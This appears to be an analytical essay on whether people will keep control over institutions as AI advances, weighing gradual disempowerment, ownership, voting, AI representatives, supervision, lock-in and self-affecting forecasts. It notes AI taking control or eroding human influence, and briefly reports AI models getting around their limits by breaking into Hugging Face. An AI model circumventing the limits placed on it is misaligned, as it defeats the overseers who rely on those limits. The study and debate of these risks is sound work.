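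Long studies are especially prone to selection bias. The people who rely on AI most may drop out when researchers ask them to work without it, which would make reliance look less harmful than it is. People who already struggle may also turn to AI more, which would make reliance look more harmful than it is. By 2050, researchers in rich countries may find few adults who have never used an AI assistant to serve as a comparison group. Fan proposes collecting evidence now by linking people's usage records, with their consent, to later tests without AI, and by randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

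The assistants will change too. The Turkish students who got hints and those who got answers used the same underlying model, so the difference in their exam results came from a design choice that any developer could copy or reverse. Anyone who bases a forecast for 2075 on today's chatbots is assuming that companies will keep making the same choice. Companies have a reason to do so because users approve of agreeable answers, but regulation or parents' demands could lead them to choose differently.

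Nearly all the participants in these studies learned to read, argue and make decisions before they had an AI assistant. A child who has had one since she started school may miss some of that practice, or may form other skills that today's tests don't measure. Losing some skills matters little to autonomy. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who use satellite navigation still control their lives, even though they can't steer by the stars. A woman in 2075 would lose much more if she couldn't tell whether an assistant's advice served her interests. No study has yet followed a child long enough to show whether growing up with AI makes that more likely.

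## Arguments about human control over the coming century

Researchers cannot run an experiment to find out how much control people will have in 2075, so they have to argue from premises about institutions, incentives and technology. Their arguments are easier to judge when readers know which premise each critic rejects.

### Early statements

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in rich countries would be four to eight times as well off within a century and might work only 15 hours a week. He thought their lasting problem would be how to use their free time. Incomes have risen about as much as he expected, but most full-time employees still work more than 30 hours a week. Keynes had assumed that people would take most of the gains as leisure.

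Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that thinking machines would soon surpass people and that we should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". He did not explain how, but in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) the mathematician Norbert Wiener described one way it could happen, in which a machine acts so much faster than its operators that they notice a badly chosen goal only after the damage is done. More recent writers also ask whether people could lose control to machines that do what companies and governments want.

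### How gradual disempowerment would work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose collective control without any AI system trying to take it. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work.
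2. AI that does most tasks better and more cheaply will end that dependence.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will follow other incentives, such as growth or security, even where these conflict with what people want.
4. Changes in the economy, culture and the state will reinforce one another.
5. People will eventually lose the means to reverse the process.

A government that mistreats its nurses, engineers and soldiers today risks strikes, emigration, lower tax revenue and even mutiny. It therefore has reasons to keep people healthy and educated, whether or not its leaders care about them. If AI ran the hospitals and guarded the borders, and the government taxed AI companies instead of wages, those reasons would disappear. People could still vote and protest, but they could no longer withhold anything the government needed.

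Companies that kept human staff would lose customers to competitors that replaced theirs with AI. As wages shrank, ordinary people would account for less of total spending, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. Culture could also drift in harmful directions. In the past, groups whose beliefs stopped them from working or raising children lost out to other groups, which limited how far harmful ideas could spread. That limit would weaken if AI did the work and also supplied most of the news, songs and companionship.

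These changes could reinforce each other. AI companies could use their profits to fund election campaigns and buy media, and the politicians they supported could then loosen the rules on replacing workers. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first because culture shapes the values by which people judge markets and governments. It offers as evidence the disputed claim that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics. When Guess, Malhotra and colleagues altered volunteers' Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months around the 2020 US election, the volunteers' political attitudes hardly changed.

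The nearest existing parallel is a state funded by oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of states that can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing their work. The paper adds that most people in such countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil income on public jobs and services. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. The parallel therefore supports the narrower claim that a government can more easily deny its people a say when it doesn't need their taxes, though strong institutions may survive the change.

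*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A country that depends on AI to run its power grid but could still replace the system is not disempowered. AI researchers' median probability estimate of 10% covers gradual, permanent loss of influence as well as extinction.

### Ownership

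Tom Davidson, who built the feedback model of AI research, rejects the argument that people will lose influence because they lose their wages. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Aligned AI systems, which pursue what their users want, could invest for those users. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it.

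Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year, of which $60 billion goes to wages and $40 billion to owners of capital. The poorer half of the population earns a quarter of the wages and owns 2% of the capital, so it receives $15.8 billion. AI then triples output and ends paid work, so all income goes to owners of capital. The poorer half now receives 2% of $300 billion, or $6 billion. A tax of about 7% on all income, paid out equally to everyone, would restore the poorer half's original income.

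This example supports Davidson on the economics, since people as a group stay rich and a small tax protects the poorer half. But that half would depend on the state to collect the tax and pay it out every year. If a government stopped the payments, they would have nothing to fall back on, unlike a worker who loses her savings but can still earn more. The objection from ownership holds for most people only if the state keeps serving those whose work it doesn't need, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

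Whether people remain the only owners is also a legal choice. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a form of corporation for AI agents. It considers the objection that this could leave AI systems controlling much of the economy, and answers that protection against most kinds of disempowerment would have to be political.

Davidson agrees that wealth would become very concentrated. He guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves everyone powerless, even presidents and company heads, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The distinction might matter little to most families, because they would lose their influence either way.

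### Voting and resistance

Citizens who no longer work could still vote. Retired people do little paid work today, yet democratic governments protect their pensions because they vote in large numbers. This counts against the premise that governments serve people only when they need their labour. The example is not decisive, because pensioners live among workers who want pensions protected for their parents and for their own old age.

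*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how elections could continue but matter less. Representatives would approve recommendations from AI, and power would move to the systems that produce them. A minister who chooses between three plans for flood defences has little influence if nobody in her department can tell why the system left out a fourth. This argument also depends on nobody outside the department being able to check the system. An opposition party with its own capable AI might find the missing plan and campaign on it.

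The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the idea that the drift in the economy, culture and the state would only reinforce itself. He thinks such scenarios wrongly treat society as passive. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths, which would make a worldwide and permanent loss of control less likely.

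Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed their scripts, but a strike by people whose work nobody needs puts no pressure on an employer. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early. Similarly, differences between countries protect people only if countries that keep people in charge can compete with countries that don't.

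Davidson adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. That is a good reason to expect some correction, but a weaker one if each change makes the next response harder, for example because a ministry has dismissed the staff who could have run it without AI.

### Assistants that act for their users

Davidson thinks many of the problems of overseeing AI could be solved if everyone had an AI assistant that pursued their political interests. The assistant could read every bill, explain it and object in time, which challenges the premise that people couldn't keep up with institutions run by machines. He also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could give people more control over what happens, because the AI might be so much more competent than they are.

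*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, by a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, responds that companies and governments will also have AI assistants, and stronger ones. A tenant in a dispute with a large property company now faces other people and can sometimes outwit them, but her cheap model may one day face one with far more computing power. The company can also design its AI systems to work together, while a million tenants' assistants each serve a different user. The author expects personal assistants to help somewhat but thinks people also need a state designed to empower its citizens.

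How much the inequality matters depends on the dispute. If the question is whether a lease allows a rent increase, a competent assistant can find the clause, and a stronger opponent can't change what it says. In lobbying or open-ended bargaining, extra computing power may give a steady advantage. Researchers know little about how AI systems of unequal strength negotiate, and the author's group had to cut nearly all its experiments on this for lack of money.

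A reader's comment under the same post proposes that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative, and that these representatives debate in a parliament as large as the population. This would make citizens more equal, but they would have to trust the government that ran the system. Zvi is more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He calls disempowerment the baseline outcome even if AI is aligned with its users, because people will voluntarily give it more and more power. His argument assumes that people will keep doing this after they have seen the consequences.

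### Narayanan and Kapoor on supervising AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that AI will end institutions' dependence on people. They argue that AI will spread slowly, and they expect people and organisations to stay in control, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling AI. Office workers would move into this work much as factory workers moved from lifting and hammering to operating machines. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which also depends on the access people give it to money, machines and legal authority. Companies have reason to limit that access because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

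Radiology has followed this pattern so far. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. AI didn't replace them, but the staffing figure doesn't measure how much control they have over the AI's results.

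People who supervise AI can't check all its work. Suppose an insurer's AI settles 100,000 claims a day and a supervisor can review 100. If one claim in 100 is wrong, she has a 63% chance of seeing at least one error each day, so she will soon notice. If one in 10,000 contains a disastrous error, ten people suffer every day, but she has only a 1% chance of seeing one of those claims on a given day. To prevent such rare errors, she needs limits set in advance, such as a rule that the system can't refuse cancer treatment without a doctor's signature. Narayanan and Kapoor count such limits as control, along with audits and monitoring.

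AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough without alignment. A system that has a good understanding of the limits placed on it may find ways around them, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* questions the comparison with factories. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed their brains, but it isn't clear what work would be left for them once machines replaced brains too.

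Narayanan and Kapoor's view also depends on how quickly AI changes society. Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion that part of his disagreement is with claims that AI will transform society within a year or two, which would leave little time to use ordinary policy tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may be gradual at first and still become unlike those of any earlier technology.

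Some of their predictions can already be tested. They expected that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI systems have since roughly matched professional forecasters on Metaculus and have beaten skilled debaters and canvassers at changing opinions. Neither result refutes the predictions, because the AI systems only matched the forecasters, and people can change their minds about a policy without acting against their own interests. But both results weaken the case that people will keep a clear advantage in these skills.

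### The case that assistants enlarge freedom

AI could also give people more control over their own lives than they have ever had. An assistant that deals with forms and bookings leaves its user more time for what she has chosen to do. It can give her knowledge she would otherwise have to buy from a lawyer or do without. It can also act for her in exercising rights that were previously too much trouble to use. For example, a man who looks after his disabled brother may be entitled to a tax credit and a cheaper water tariff but claim neither because each application takes an evening.

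Saved time becomes free time only if nobody else claims it. Keynes's forecast of more leisure failed on this point, and Danish chatbot users didn't work measurably shorter hours either. Knowledge from an AI helps users only if the advice is honest and they can judge it or safely trust it. Experiments on reliance suggest they often can't.

Whether AI assistants help people represent themselves depends on how institutions respond. If assistants can write a good appeal in seconds, an office that used to receive 1,000 appeals a year might receive 100,000. The office could use its own AI to answer them and correct many more mistakes. Or it could introduce a fee or shorten the deadline, in which case a carer appealing on a brother's behalf would be no better off.

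Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, sets out the opposite view, that AI will ultimately absorb power from people instead of giving it to them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells an AI assistant. Both views could be right about the same family if an assistant saved them hours every week while they lost all influence over the companies and offices it deals with.

### What each view predicts for 2035

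Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of economic output, how many major company decisions it makes and how much popular content it produces. These figures would measure how far AI has replaced people, but not whether people have lost influence as a result. The table lists, for each view, outcomes that should occur by 2035 if its premises are true.

| What to observe | Gradual disempowerment | Narayanan and Kapoor | Assistants enlarge freedom |
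|---|---|---|---|
| Wages as a share of national income | Falling quickly where AI can do the work | Fairly stable, as jobs shift to controlling AI | May fall, if other income replaces them |
| Staff response to wrong AI recommendations | They approve most of them | They catch most serious ones, or fixed limits do | Users can contest them successfully |
| Disputes between individuals and institutions | Institutions win more often | Little change | Individuals win more often |
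| Government policy | Responds less to people whose work the state doesn't need | Responds about as well as before | Responds better, as more people take part |

Employers could learn more from reliance drills than from falling wages or a fall in the number of AI recommendations that staff reject. Davidson also expects wages to fall, so a fall would do little to resolve the disagreement. Fewer rejections would also be weak evidence, since staff should reject fewer recommendations as AI improves.

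Gradual disempowerment also has no predicted date. If people still have plenty of influence in 2035, the argument may be wrong, or AI may not yet be good enough to replace them. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by comparing occupations. If AI can do nearly all the work of translators by 2035 but little of the work of nurses, the argument implies that governments and employers will have become less responsive to translators. If they haven't, the premise that influence depends on being needed will look much weaker.

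### Lock-in

No ruler has been able to preserve their institutions and values indefinitely, because leaders die, officials reinterpret their orders, soldiers refuse them and rivals invade. Advanced AI could remove these sources of change and make institutions or values last for centuries, a possibility known as lock-in. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a government could give AI systems a detailed statement of its goals, store exact copies and keep checking the working systems against them. AI officials and police would not age or change sides. If no outside power could defeat such a government, it might last for millions of years.

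Ordinary lock-in is weaker because people can still reverse the choice. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's railways, where Parliament settled a conflict over track widths in 1846. Choosing a new width later would have been extremely expensive, but it was always possible.

A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Someone who saw it established in 2060 could predict the politics of 2160 with far more confidence than anyone has had before.

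A forecaster in 2026 would gain nothing from this stability, because she doesn't know what people will lock in. If she thinks that two opposite constitutions are equally likely to win in 2050, her forecast for 2500 is an even split between them. She can improve that forecast only by studying the choices that will decide between them, most of which people will make within a few decades.

It is uncertain whether lock-in is possible. A rule against "harmful speech" would need new interpretations as people invented new ways to communicate, and small differences in interpretation could add up over centuries. The argument also requires one power, or a stable group of powers, to have no serious rivals, but Jedlička expects countries to diverge. Even if lock-in is possible, it need not end human control. A society could lock in regular elections and the right to replace any AI system, which would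 protect people's ability to change everything else.

### Forecasts that change decisions

The choices people make before any lock-in depend partly on what they expect. Sarma and colleagues describe how optimistic forecasts of AI attract money and talent and make regulation seem urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and that many forecasts can therefore contain the same mistake.

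Jedlička thinks the expectation of extremely advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before any such system exists, and calls this a "social singularity". He compares the effect to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure.

In 2026, chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They asked because AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

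In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and CBS News reported that President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A shared slowdown might also suit companies that are already ahead, so the calls for one may not be purely a response to danger.

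Nobody could have predicted these reactions by extending a trend in computing power, yet they affect how much time parliaments, courts and schools will have to adapt. A forecast of human autonomy is therefore partly a forecast of people's decisions. Suppose the chance of losing collective control by 2100 is 10% if governments manage the pace of AI development effectively and 30% if they don't. If both cases are equally likely, the overall forecast is 20%. But if publishing that forecast alarms governments enough to raise the chance of effective management to 80%, the true probability falls to 14%, making the published figure too high.

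Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react can, under fairly general conditions, find a figure that stays correct after publication. If a forecast of 14% would raise the chance of pacing only to 70%, and reactions to forecasts in between change proportionally, the right figure to publish is about 15.5%. But nobody knows how governments will react to a forecast about 2100. A forecaster can avoid much of the problem by publishing the 10% and the 30% separately. Governments can then see how much depends on their decision, and the forecaster doesn't have to guess what they will decide.
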